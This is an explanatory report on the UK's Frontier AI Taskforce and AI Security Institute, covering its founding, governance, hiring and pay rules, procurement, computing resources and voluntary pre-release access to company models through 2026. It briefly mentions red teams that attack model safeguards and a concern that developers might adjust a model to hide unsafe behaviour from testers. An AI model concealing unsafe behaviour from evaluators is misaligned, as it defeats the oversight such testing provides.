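# The UK Frontier AI Taskforce and AI Security Institute as a "start-up inside government"

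## How the Taskforce was set up and became the AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the UK government. It tests frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, before and after companies release them, and informs policymakers about the risks. The government announced the unit in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, committed an initial £100 million to it, and has since renamed it three times. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who has chaired it since June 2023, described it as "a start-up inside government".

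He meant that a British ministry would hire machine-learning researchers from companies and universities and let them work at the pace of a young firm, while the unit remained part of the ministry and followed its rules. Those two aims are hard to combine, and within three months the government had given two rather different accounts of how free the unit would be.

### Why ministers wanted their own researchers

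In early 2023 the British state had almost nobody who could examine these models at first hand. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which took in the new unit, employed roughly 1,500 civil servants. When Hogarth arrived in June, only one of them was a frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join in April. Hogarth described this in September in the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), as the unit was by then called. He also quoted Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who had said in May that nobody in government "could get it right", and replied that this could not be allowed to stay true.

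Hogarth argued for government testing partly because useful and dangerous abilities often come together. A model that writes better software may also make cyberattacks easier, and one that models biology well may help somebody build a weapon. Someone therefore has to run evaluations, which are structured tests of a model's abilities or of how well its safeguards hold. If only the developers run these tests, he wrote, they are "marking their own homework".

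The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper for Parliament published in November, added two reasons. The first was that most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies that built them, and nobody outside could verify the results. The second was that some tests depend on classified information, which a tester may need to judge whether a model's answer about a weapon is dangerous. The government concluded that only governments could run such evaluations.

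The start-up label referred to how quickly the unit worked and how it attracted staff, not to its legal status. Hogarth promised to hire "at start-up speed" and to give researchers the resources they would find at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (May 2024), he called the unit's safety tests and open-source testing software "products" and argued that government could keep up with the technology only if it could "ship fast and iterate".

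### Who answered to whom

On 18 June 2023 ministers announced Hogarth as chair. He had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written the annual *State of AI* report since 2018. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he would report directly to the Prime Minister, then Rishi Sunak, and to the Technology Secretary.

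The officials around Hogarth worked under Ollie Ilott, a civil servant whom he introduced as director in September. Ilott came straight from Downing Street, where he had led the Prime Minister's domestic private office, and had earlier run the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team in the first year of the pandemic. He knew how Whitehall worked and whom to call, which made him a good match for Hogarth, who knew the AI industry but admitted that he was still learning to speak "civil service".

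The advisory board also combined AI researchers with national security officials. The researchers included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Paul Christiano, a co-founder of the Alignment Research Center. The officials included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising GP, could advise on AI's uses in medicine. The vice-chair, Matt Clifford, was also one of the Prime Minister's two representatives for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, which he was helping to organise. The mix follows from the argument about secrets, because researchers who can test a model need officials to tell them which answers would help an attacker.

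Ministers modelled the new unit on the Vaccine Taskforce of the COVID-19 pandemic. In June they promised it the same agility and "delegated authority", so that the chair and the team could make decisions quickly, but they did not specify which decisions they were delegating. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), in which a later government announced a different AI unit, credited the Vaccine Taskforce's results to "an empowered unit, with clear accountability to the Prime Minister". On that account, ministers mainly borrowed the arrangement of a chair with a mandate and direct access to the Prime Minister.

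The Taskforce had "delegated authority" but still had to follow government spending rules. In September, it explained in a background note to its progress report that it "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". Its Accounting Officer, the person who answers to Parliament for a department's spending, was DSIT's Permanent Secretary, the most senior official in the ministry. DSIT's ministers were accountable to Parliament for the unit. Its costs went into DSIT's annual accounts and faced the same Treasury controls as other departmental spending, and DSIT's usual policy on conflicts of interest covered its appointments.

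The June and September statements are compatible, but only if the first is read narrowly. Hogarth could steer the research, approach people and set priorities, but he did not gain a separate route to the money. Much of the unit's speed therefore had to come from persuasion. It was unusually well placed for this because the Prime Minister wanted it to succeed and its director had just come from his private office. That advantage depended on the people involved, so copying the unit's formal structure would not reproduce it. Working within the ordinary rules evidently took effort. After almost a year in the job, Hogarth referred to "the difficulties and bureaucracy we've overcome" without describing them.

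### Why a unit inside a ministry

The AI Security Institute describes itself on its website as a directorate of DSIT, which is a division of the ministry with no legal existence of its own. Ministers could in principle have set it up as a regulator or as an arm's-length body, a public organisation that ministers fund but do not run from day to day.

The UK government wrote in its November 2023 paper that the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". It would not certify systems as safe or be responsible for decisions to release them. This fitted government policy at the time. Hogarth warned in his May 2024 report that premature or very broad regulation could damage innovation, and noted that the UK had introduced no new AI legislation. The decision also had a practical side, because ministers hoped the institute could act as a "trusted intermediary" for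 information that companies do not readily share, and a company may tell a research partner things it would withhold from a regulator.

The drawback was that the institute lacked power over companies. In September 2024 TIME's *Geoffrey Irving* (2024), a profile of one of the institute's research directors, noted that companies were giving access to their models under voluntary, non-binding commitments. A future AISI could look more like a regulator, able to compel them, if the new government wanted that. Irving thought that some pressure on companies was appropriate and that it had so far moved many of them to cooperate. But they might stop cooperating if AISI found something seriously wrong with a valuable product, and the obvious remedy would be to give it a regulator's powers.

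The paper gives no reason why ministers passed over an arm's-length body, so the reasons have to be inferred. A ministry can open a directorate quickly because it already has staff, payroll and accounts. Testers inside it work close to the security agencies, and their findings reach ministers without a formal handover between organisations. An arm's-length body takes longer to set up but offers some distance from politics, which is valuable when the same ministers are also trying to promote the industry. DSIT had this overlap. The official biography of Ilott in his next post, the UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, lists both "AI opportunities" and AISI among his responsibilities, so one person oversaw both the promotion and the testing of AI.

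The government wanted researchers at work before a summit in November 2023, and a unit in the ministry was probably the only option that could have been ready in time. It is easier to criticise as a permanent arrangement, because ministers can change the unit's name, remit and location without asking anyone outside government, and they have since changed all three.

### What changed with each name

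The original Taskforce was meant to carry out safety research and build up British capabilities in foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT. On 7 September 2023 it was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, which put the emphasis on risks from the most advanced models. The larger change came on 2 November, at the Bletchley Park summit, when the government turned the Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reported that safety research and evaluations went to the institute, while finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening the UK's AI capabilities stayed in DSIT as policy functions.

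The split gave AISI a single purpose and the money to pursue it. Ministers promised to repeat the Taskforce's 2024–25 budget every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the funds. The AI Security Institute now reports funding of £66 million a year.

The organisation took its third new name, AI Security Institute (AISI), on 14 February 2025. In a review of that year, AISI said the name reflected "a clearer, more focused remit". Its research lists show some of this narrowing. In 2023 the government's priorities for evaluation included bias, discrimination and effects on democracy, as well as weapons, cybercrime and loss of human control over AI. By November 2026 the examples on AISI's website were cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment (whether systems behave as intended), control, autonomy, influence on people and the resilience of society. Bias and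 discrimination were no longer among them. Loss of control remains prominent, so "security" covers more than hackers and terrorists.

The unit has also survived two changes of Prime Minister, from Sunak to Keir Starmer in July 2024 and then to Andy Burnham, who was in office by July 2026. Its duties grew in October 2026, when the AI minister gave AISI a "significant role" in developing a shared understanding of technical standards (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*).

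### Who has led it

Hogarth has been chair throughout. In November 2023 the government planned to recruit a chief executive, but a year later the institute still had a director, Ilott, who reviewed its progress with Leung, its chief technology officer, in *Our First Year*. His successors have had the same title. In August 2025 Ilott became DSIT's interim director general for AI, overseeing the institute from one level up. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* named Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, as his replacement.

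Beaumont returned to GCHQ the following summer and Henry de Zoete replaced him, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). De Zoete had been Sunak's AI adviser until July 2024 and, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*, had led the work of setting up the institute. *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026) reported his return that March as a part-time adviser. The new chief strategy officer, Nate Burnikell, was also involved early on, as head of safety in the original Taskforce, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*.

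Jade Leung, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, joined in October 2023. Hogarth announced her as chief technology officer in the fourth progress report, which techUK (2024) dates to 20 May 2024. From August 2025 she split her time between AISI and Downing Street, where she was the Prime Minister's AI adviser (Markson, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*, 2025). She gave up both jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became vice-chair of AISI (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

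Geoffrey Irving's promotion to chief scientist is harder to date. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, announced him as a research director in February 2024, and Hogarth still listed him as one in May. Irving wrote *Why I joined AISI* later in 2024, after the Seoul summit in May. Its heading lists him as chief scientist and uses the name AI Safety Institute, so he was probably promoted before the institute was renamed in February 2025. By November 2026 the AI Security Institute was calling him its former chief scientist.

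| Post | Holder | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Ian Hogarth | Since June 2023 |
| Director | Ollie Ilott | September 2023 (announced) to autumn 2025 |
| Interim director | Adam Beaumont | Autumn 2025 to August 2026 |
| Director | Henry de Zoete | Since August 2026 |
| Chief technology officer | Jade Leung | May 2024 (announced) to September 2026 |
| Vice-chair | Jade Leung | Since autumn 2026 |
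| Chief scientist | Geoffrey Irving | After May 2024, probably before February 2025; left the post by November 2026 |
| Chief strategy officer | Nate Burnikell | Since August 2026 |

### Which department it belongs to now

On 22 July 2026 Burnham's government announced that it would break up DSIT and share out its functions. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) states that responsibility for AISI "will move to the Cabinet Office", the ministry that supports the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. Two days later the Cabinet Office said AISI would move to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new body that combines Downing Street with the Cabinet Office's core functions. Both descriptions refer to the same place at the centre of government.

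AISI probably now belongs to the Cabinet Office, within the Prime Minister's new office. AISI's website still placed it in DSIT in November 2026, but that text looks out of date, since UKTN was already calling DSIT "now scrapped" in August and the Cabinet Office published Leung's new appointment in September. Neither July announcement set a date for the transfer or named the Accounting Officer who would take over responsibility for AISI's spending from DSIT's Permanent Secretary.

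The same office houses the new AI Taskforce, which is a different body from the Taskforce of 2023. Lord Vallance chairs it, and its job is to run the government's AI strategy and spread the use of AI in public services. Ministers separated the public services work from safety testing in November 2023. The two are now in the same office again, in separate units, although Leung advises the AI Taskforce on security while serving as AISI's vice-chair. AISI's leaders also address the Prime Minister themselves, and on 30 November 2026 the institute published de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

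## Recruiting and paying researchers under civil service rules

AISI has direct access to the Prime Minister but must still follow the law on civil service hiring. Section 10 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires departments to appoint "on merit on the basis of fair and open competition". Stuart (2024), the First Civil Service Commissioner, reminded departments of this in a letter in August 2024. In practice, a department advertises a post, publishes its criteria and compares everyone who applies. AISI wanted people whom AI companies were also trying to hire. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), such candidates normally go from application to starting work in one week.

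### Exceptions and class approvals

Section 12 of the same Act lets the Civil Service Commission, the independent regulator of civil service recruitment, exempt some appointments from open competition. The exception must either meet a justified need of the civil service or serve a government employment initiative, such as a scheme for veterans. AISI uses the first ground. A department has to show why it cannot run a competition and why no existing civil servant has the skills. *Exceptions to recruitment on merit*, which Owen wrote when she was the Commission's interim chief executive, gave AI as an example of a field in which the civil service struggles to recruit.

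Departments made 6,977 exceptions in 2023–24, about 7% of all civil service appointments, according to Civil Service World's *Appointments row*. They approve most of these themselves, for up to two years. The Commission must agree to anything longer, to a second exception for the same person within 12 months, and to any exception at or above Pay Band 2 of the Senior Civil Service, roughly director level. It must also agree to any exception with a salary at or above that band's minimum. The minimum was £97,000 when Owen wrote, and many AISI engineers earn more.

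In 2023 the Taskforce brought in researchers on secondments and fixed-term contracts, two established kinds of exception. A secondee keeps a job elsewhere, while a fixed-term appointee becomes a civil servant until the contract ends. DSIT was still using exceptions in 2024, making 13 such appointments in July and three more by 30 August. DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request explained that many recent ones were technical staff on short terms at AISI. On the day DSIT published those figures, Stuart opened a review of recent exceptions across government because of public interest in some of them. The Commission later said it was satisfied with how departments were using exceptions.

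AISI approached the Commission in 2024, and together they piloted class approvals. Under a class approval, the Commission examines the type of job and the selection method before the department has identified candidates, and the department can then make several excepted appointments of that kind. The appointments are still for fixed terms, but DSIT no longer has to submit a business case for each candidate while a company is making the same person an offer.

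At first the Commission let AISI appoint only a small number of people, in specified types of role, and required technical and behavioural interviews. DSIT regularly reports each appointee's details, and the Commission checks that the appointments met its conditions. Once AISI had improved its processes and reporting, the Commission raised the number of exceptions DSIT could make. It has since extended the approach to other organisations. The Commission's account of the pilot is favourable, but the Commission helped to design the pilot, and the account gives no figure for how much time AISI saved.

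Every six months the Civil Service Commission also publishes the names of people appointed under such approvals at or above Pay Band 2. Its list for April to September 2025, *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2*, contains 15 AISI appointees, all on 24-month temporary appointments. Benjamin Hilton appears as Head of Alignment and Vicky Langstone as Head of Testing. The other posts include a chief information security officer, a senior research scientist and several software engineers. The engineers are probably listed because of their pay, since the Commission's bands can refer to salary as well as grade and an engineer would not normally rank with directors. The list leaves out anyone below the threshold and anyone whose name DSIT withheld for confidentiality, so it covers only part of AISI's use of exceptions.

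AISI does not hire everyone this way. One of the 15 was a technical programme manager, but in 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, AISI* advertised a post with the same title under fair and open competition. The use of the exception therefore depends on circumstances as well as on the job. An institute has a stronger case for it if it needs somebody at once, or wants one particular person, than if it can wait for applications.

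### Interviews, nationality and vetting

Applicants for technical posts send a CV and a short written statement. They then take one or two skills assessments, such as a technical interview or a coding test at home, and have two to four interviews, including a conversation with AISI's leaders. This is the general pattern in the AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, its careers page. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, an advert for researchers who attack models' safeguards to find weaknesses, lists six possible stages:

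1. an initial assessment of the application
2. a screening call
3. a research interview
4. a technical assessment
5. a behavioural interview
6. a final interview with senior leaders

Six stages would be hard to fit into a week, so AISI probably still hires more slowly than the companies, even with class approvals. For non-technical posts, it no longer requires candidates to answer in the "STAR" format (situation, task, action, result), a civil service convention that outsiders often find strange.

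AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Non-technical staff must meet the ordinary civil service nationality rules, for example by holding Commonwealth citizenship or indefinite leave to remain. Applicants still need to check each advert, because AISI put a programme manager post on the technical pay scale but applied the ordinary rules and offered no visa sponsorship.

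Security vetting narrows the field further. Everyone needs a criminal record check and baseline clearance, and in its red team advert AISI strongly preferred people who could also pass a Counter Terrorism Check. That check and the next level, Security Clearance, usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK. Developed Vetting, for the most sensitive work, usually requires ten. One chemical and biological research post, which IT Jobs Watch reposted as *Research Scientist*, required Developed Vetting and so was largely restricted to UK nationals. A researcher AISI recruits from California may therefore be unable to work on classified questions, which were one of the main reasons for putting the testers inside government.

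### How the pay works

AISI's technical staff fall outside DDaT (Digital, Data and Technology), the government's standard pay framework for technologists. In its job adverts, AISI says this is because the jobs require specialist knowledge of frontier AI. Staff receive a base salary plus a technical talent allowance that brings their pay closer to market rates. The allowance is paid monthly and staff can spend it as they like, but it is excluded when calculating the employer's pension contribution.

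In the 2026 programme manager advert, the top Level 6 salary of £135,000 consists of a base of £68,770 and an allowance of £66,230. The employer contributes 28.97% of the base to the pension, or about £19,900 a year, compared with about £39,100 if the same rate applied to the full £135,000. The allowance does not count towards the pension, so the package is less generous than the headline salary suggests. The £19,200 difference is not cash that the employee would otherwise have received, though, because the civil service scheme is a defined benefit one, which pays a pension linked to earnings.

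The same advert could mislead applicants about this. Its standard benefits paragraph gives a contribution of £24,624, or 28.97% of the whole package, on a salary of £85,000. The careers page and the red team advert both limit the contribution to base salary, which would make it about £12,300.

The red team advert, which closed on 30 September 2026, offered higher base salaries. At Level 6, the base rose by £5,835 and the maximum allowance fell by the same amount. This left the total unchanged but raised the employer's pension contribution by about £1,700.

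| Level | Base salary | Allowance | Total | Employer's pension contribution (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | £11,500 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | £13,700 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | £17,900 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | £21,600 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | £21,600 |

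Only senior leaders earn more than £145,000. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised a salary of £230,000 to £240,000 for a *Chief Research Officer* to lead it alongside its director. That salary probably needed approval from the Chief Secretary to the Treasury, the minister in charge of public spending. Such approval is compulsory above set thresholds, although the UK government's *Guidance for the approval of senior pay* (2025) describes the process as scrutiny, not a cap.

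AI companies pay their most sought-after researchers far more. TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023) put the top salaries at several million dollars a year. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that many of AISI's staff had given up multimillion-dollar packages. The £145,000 ceiling is about $195,000 by the newspaper's conversion, so a $2 million package would be worth roughly ten times as much. The gap is presumably smaller for ordinary engineers. Companies can also offer shares, which a ministry cannot.

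AISI competes for researchers by offering early access to unreleased models, computing power and the freedom to do research without having to support a product. Its recruiters approach people directly instead of waiting for them to apply. Hogarth, who worked unpaid, told TIME in 2023 that recruits were willing to take "a real pay cut". Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who studied computer science at Harvard, chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco and now leads one of its red teams.

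*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) also credits AISI with drawing top technical talent into government despite the lower pay. It cites the Commission's account of the pilot as evidence, so this is not a separate finding. The growth in staff is better evidence that the approach works.

### Counting the staff

The unit had one frontier AI researcher in June 2023. It had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024, by Hogarth's count, and over 100 by June 2026, according to the chief research officer advert. The class approvals were at most a few months old in May 2024, so most of the first year's growth must have been due to ordinary exceptions, a well-connected chair and the Prime Minister's support.

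The New York Times wrote in May 2026 that the AI Safety Institute had "roughly 100 employees", but the institute's advert for a *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, which closed in April, gave the total as around 250. The lower number almost certainly covers only researchers and engineers. The other 150 or so would include policy officials and staff who handle recruitment, finance, buildings and security. A government that wants 100 researchers should therefore budget for a much larger organisation.

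In his early progress reports, Hogarth also measured the team by its researchers' combined years of experience in the field. This was a reasonable way to show that a very small team was experienced, but it is less useful for judging an established institute. Ten people with five years each have the same total as two people with 25. The total also leaves out what they worked on, whether they are full-time and how soon their contracts end.

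### Short contracts and departures

The 24-month contracts that DSIT reported in April 2025, including those of the heads of alignment and testing, will run out around spring 2027. DSIT needs the Commission's approval to extend contracts at that level of pay. The staff could instead apply for permanent posts in open competition, but AISI would then face the delay that it used the exceptions to avoid.

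Several prominent people have already left their roles. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who was the only researcher in June 2023, announced in August 2024 that he was leaving the civil service after two years, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Yarin Gal, an early research director, has also left that post.

AISI's largest known loss of staff came in mid-2026, mainly from its Alignment Team. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, left for family reasons to return to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a nonprofit, as he explained in *Reflections on AISI* (Irving, 2026). *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported the nonprofit's launch that June as Sequent. Now called Resolution, it works on alignment. *Resolution (fka Sequent)* (Irving et al., 2026) named Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau of the Alignment Team among the founders and said that more of the team's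 researchers were joining.

AISI also has to compete for staff with charities such as Resolution. Resolution has a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, more than AISI receives in a year. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution promised pay well above nonprofit and academic norms, but without the equity that leading AI companies offer.

Three months later, Jade Leung moved from chief technology officer to vice-chair, and the Cabinet Office announced that she would also become a part-time fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. AISI had lost its two most senior full-time technical leaders within a few months, although Irving also planned to continue as an adviser.

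Neither of them left for an AI company, and neither gave low pay as the reason. Irving also thought that friction with government had eased in many ways because AISI's good results had earned it more freedom. But two senior departures are poor evidence about more junior engineers, who have less influence and may feel the pay gap more. AISI's deputy director for talent and operations is responsible for retention and staff development. The advert for chief research officer set a non-binding expectation of at least a year in post.

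### Conflicts of interest

AISI hires from the companies whose models it tests, and some of its staff will probably go back to them. Some staff told The New York Times that their time at AISI was a "tour of duty", which implies a return. A tester who hopes to work for a company may hesitate to press it about a serious flaw. Someone who has studied one developer's unreleased model could also take that knowledge to a rival. Short contracts make both problems worse, because people start looking for their next job while they are still testing.

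Staff are mostly subject to the same safeguards as any other official. People appointed by exception are civil servants, so the Civil Service Code requires them to act with integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. Owen noted that the department must carry out background checks and deal with any questions of propriety. When staff leave, the Business Appointment Rules can require them to seek permission for an outside job, and the department may impose a waiting period or restrict lobbying.

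Those rules are better suited to officials who might exploit their contacts than to researchers who remember how a safeguard failed. A wait of a few months would still help, since companies replace their models quickly. A much longer wait would discourage the people AISI most wants to hire, because they would be accepting lower pay and then a period when they could not return to their field.

DSIT made more specific arrangements for Hogarth, who had invested in more than 50 AI companies. According to DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, four of his holdings fell directly within the Taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold the first three, along with a stake in Faculty that the rules did not require him to sell. He also arranged not to profit personally from his Stability AI shares.

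DSIT based the sale prices on the companies' value in June 2023, when he became chair, so he could not profit from anything that happened afterwards. This was costly for him. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 The New York Times reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion.

Hogarth also agreed not to share confidential information with his outside interests and to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest. He remains a general partner at his fund, Plural, but takes no part in its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within AISI's scope. The agreement makes an allowance for collective funds in which he is only a minority, passive investor, so he may still have small indirect interests in such companies.

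## Buying services, securing computing power and gaining access to models

The Taskforce had to present work at the Bletchley Park summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, long before it could finish hiring. It also needed outside services, computing power and permission to test private companies' models, none of which recruits could bring with them.

### Borrowing expertise

In September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce named its first outside partners. ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR, had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. It looked for "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity company, would study how models could help attackers. Heidy Khlaaf, who led that work, had earlier led the safety evaluation of Codex, OpenAI's programming model.

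The Taskforce also planned to work with researchers at RAND, a non-profit policy institute, and at two AI safety organisations, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, the co-founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, were to join on secondment and design tests of models' effects on society.

When the Taskforce had only a handful of researchers, these partners gave it methods that some of them had already tried on real models. But the field was small, and some people had ties to both the Taskforce and its partners. Paul Christiano, for example, advised the Taskforce and had co-founded the organisation that ARC Evals was then part of.

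### What the contract notices show

In its contract notices, DSIT relied on procurement routes that any department could use. No special exemption for the Taskforce is on record, although it is often said to have bent the rules to move this fast.

On 4 September 2023 DSIT began a two-week Taskforce contract worth £88,000, according to the government database Contracts Finder (2023). The day it ended, DSIT signed a second contract, worth £406,100, to develop tests of models' cyber capabilities. The notice for the second contract, DSIT's *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023), names Trail of Bits as the supplier and labels the work "Phase 1B", so the £88,000 probably paid for the first phase. The second contract ran until 30 October, two days before the summit, and cost roughly £68,000 a week.

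DSIT received one tender and held no competition. Under the Public Contracts Regulations 2015, a department normally had to advertise a contract of this size. DSIT relied on an exception in Regulation 32, which allowed a direct award to one supplier if competition was "absent for technical reasons", provided that no reasonable alternative existed and the department had not artificially narrowed its requirements. The regulations also allowed direct awards in cases of extreme urgency, but only if the department could not have foreseen the cause. A summit that the government was organising would almost certainly not have qualified.

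DSIT wrote that Trail of Bits had a "unique capability" but did not describe it, so the claim is hard to check. It is plausible for 2023, when few security companies had tested frontier models, but it was also convenient for DSIT, which had six weeks left.

Contracts Finder lists the same £406,100 contract as a call-off from a framework, meaning a purchase on terms the government has agreed in advance with a group of suppliers. DSIT's own notice is more likely to be right, because it cites a specific legal ground. But DSIT also selected the option in that notice for purchases that fall outside the regulations altogether, even though the ground it cited comes from those regulations. Both inconsistencies look like clerical errors. Neither a direct award nor a framework call-off would have required DSIT to advertise the work openly.

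DSIT used the same ground for a £487,325 contract with Faculty, a British AI company, concluded on 5 September and published as *AI Safety Research Services*. Faculty was one of the companies in which Hogarth sold his shares. The Faculty contract and the larger of the Trail of Bits contracts totalled about £893,000, less than 1% of the Taskforce's initial £100 million.

Extending existing contracts also saved time. In early 2024 AISI bought cyber evaluations and advice for £195,434 (Find Tender, *Cyber, Safeguarding and Advisory Work*). By April, DSIT had raised this to £293,151 (Contracts Finder, 2024). The increase of exactly 50% was the most that the 2015 regulations allowed when a department added necessary services to a contract without a new procurement, so officials probably bought as much as they could before needing one. Another contract, for attacking models with the help of human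 experts, grew so much that DSIT had to publish it again on the service for larger purchases (Tender Tracker, *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts*, 2024).

AISI's later contracts were often larger, and DSIT awarded them in more ways. In October 2024 it began one worth up to £5.3 million through a dynamic purchasing system, a standing list that qualified suppliers can join at any time. Bidding closed on 9 October and the contract started 12 days later, so using a pre-approved list can be nearly as quick as a direct award. DSIT (2025) did not publish the notice until a year after bidding closed, six months after the contract had ended. A later £5 million contract for research and evaluations on cyber and autonomous capabilities went to Rethink Priorities UK, according to Stotles' *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*.

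Direct awards remain possible under the Procurement Act 2023, which replaced the old regulations in February 2025, but a department must normally announce them first. DSIT published such a notice, *International Resource* (2025), that April for work on the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science whose secretariat AISI hosts. The contract went to Mila, the Quebec research institute Yoshua Bengio founded. Bengio chairs the report and was one of the Taskforce's first advisers, so outsiders should be able to see a direct award to his institute before the department signs it.

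### Money and computing power

AISI's £66 million a year is a large budget for a body of this kind. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reported in January 2025 that its £100 million in public funding was around ten times the budget of its American counterpart. AISI also reports that it can "mobilize" more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers. It gives no period for the grants, and "mobilize" may include partners' money, so the figure can't simply be added to or subtracted from the annual budget.

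The Taskforce also borrowed computing power at first. In 2023 it worked with No 10 Data Science, a team in Downing Street, so that new researchers would arrive to find machines ready for fine-tuning (training an existing model further) and interpretability research (studying what happens inside a model).

AISI now has priority access to the AI Research Resource, a national network of supercomputers for AI research, and to the government's exascale programme for even faster machines. AISI values this computing power at more than £1.5 billion, but it shares the machines with other researchers, so this sum is not an addition to its budget. To copy this arrangement, a country without a national supercomputing programme would have to rent or build capacity, which would be expensive.

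AISI can use British supercomputers for its own experiments and for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The most capable models mostly stay on their developers' servers, so AISI needs the developers' consent to access them, however much computing power it has.

### The bargain with the companies

In May 2023 Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and persuaded each of them to let the Taskforce test new models before release. In June he announced that the companies would give "early or priority access" for research and safety purposes. TIME reported that officials had negotiated this wording with them but had not settled what it meant in practice.

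The government first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. With the weights, researchers could have run a model on secure government computers and examined its internal workings. The companies refused to consider it because the weights were their most valuable property, and if they gave them to one government, others would ask, including undemocratic ones. Officials then realised that they could run the tests they had in mind through a chat interface. They dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake.

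Another worry was that a developer able to watch tests on its own servers might adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour. The companies therefore agreed not to keep logs of AISI's tests and not to require individual testers to identify themselves. AISI had no obvious way to verify that no logs were kept, so it seems to have relied on trust for this.

AISI's testers agreed not to enter classified information and use harmless substitutes instead. Geoffrey Irving, then the chief scientist, gave the example of asking about a harmless virus, because a model that can give detailed experimental advice on that virus can do the same for a dangerous one. This compromise weakens one of the original arguments for putting the testers inside government, since officials with secret knowledge can still help choose the substitute and judge the answer, but nobody can ask the model the secret question itself.

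By the end of its first year, AISI had tested 16 models, at least three of them before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Irving told TIME that the science of evaluations was too weak to rule out every risk, and that AISI's access at the time did not allow some of the necessary experiments, which only the companies could run. He said AISI would ask for model weights again, "more intensely", if it later needed them. AISI now also reports privileged access to companies' development approaches.

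AISI had no legal right to test models, so it had to stay on good terms with the companies that made them. This is one reason some people complain that it is too close to those companies. Labour promised "binding regulation" of the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but access was still voluntary two years later.

### The interruption of autumn 2026

Officials had worried about companies withdrawing their cooperation. In September 2026 the pressure came from another government.

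Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 to a restricted group of partners on 1 September without first giving AISI access. Drawing on a Financial Times report, Kelly (2026) noted in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had never before left AISI out of its pre-release testing. Similar American organisations did get access.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and reported that a British official had confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. A senior US official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners, and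 that this was its policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the companies had launched three more models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two days before the Politico report. Mythos 5.1 is still the clearest case of a model that AISI could not access, because AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access. OpenAI declined to comment, and what it held back is less certain.

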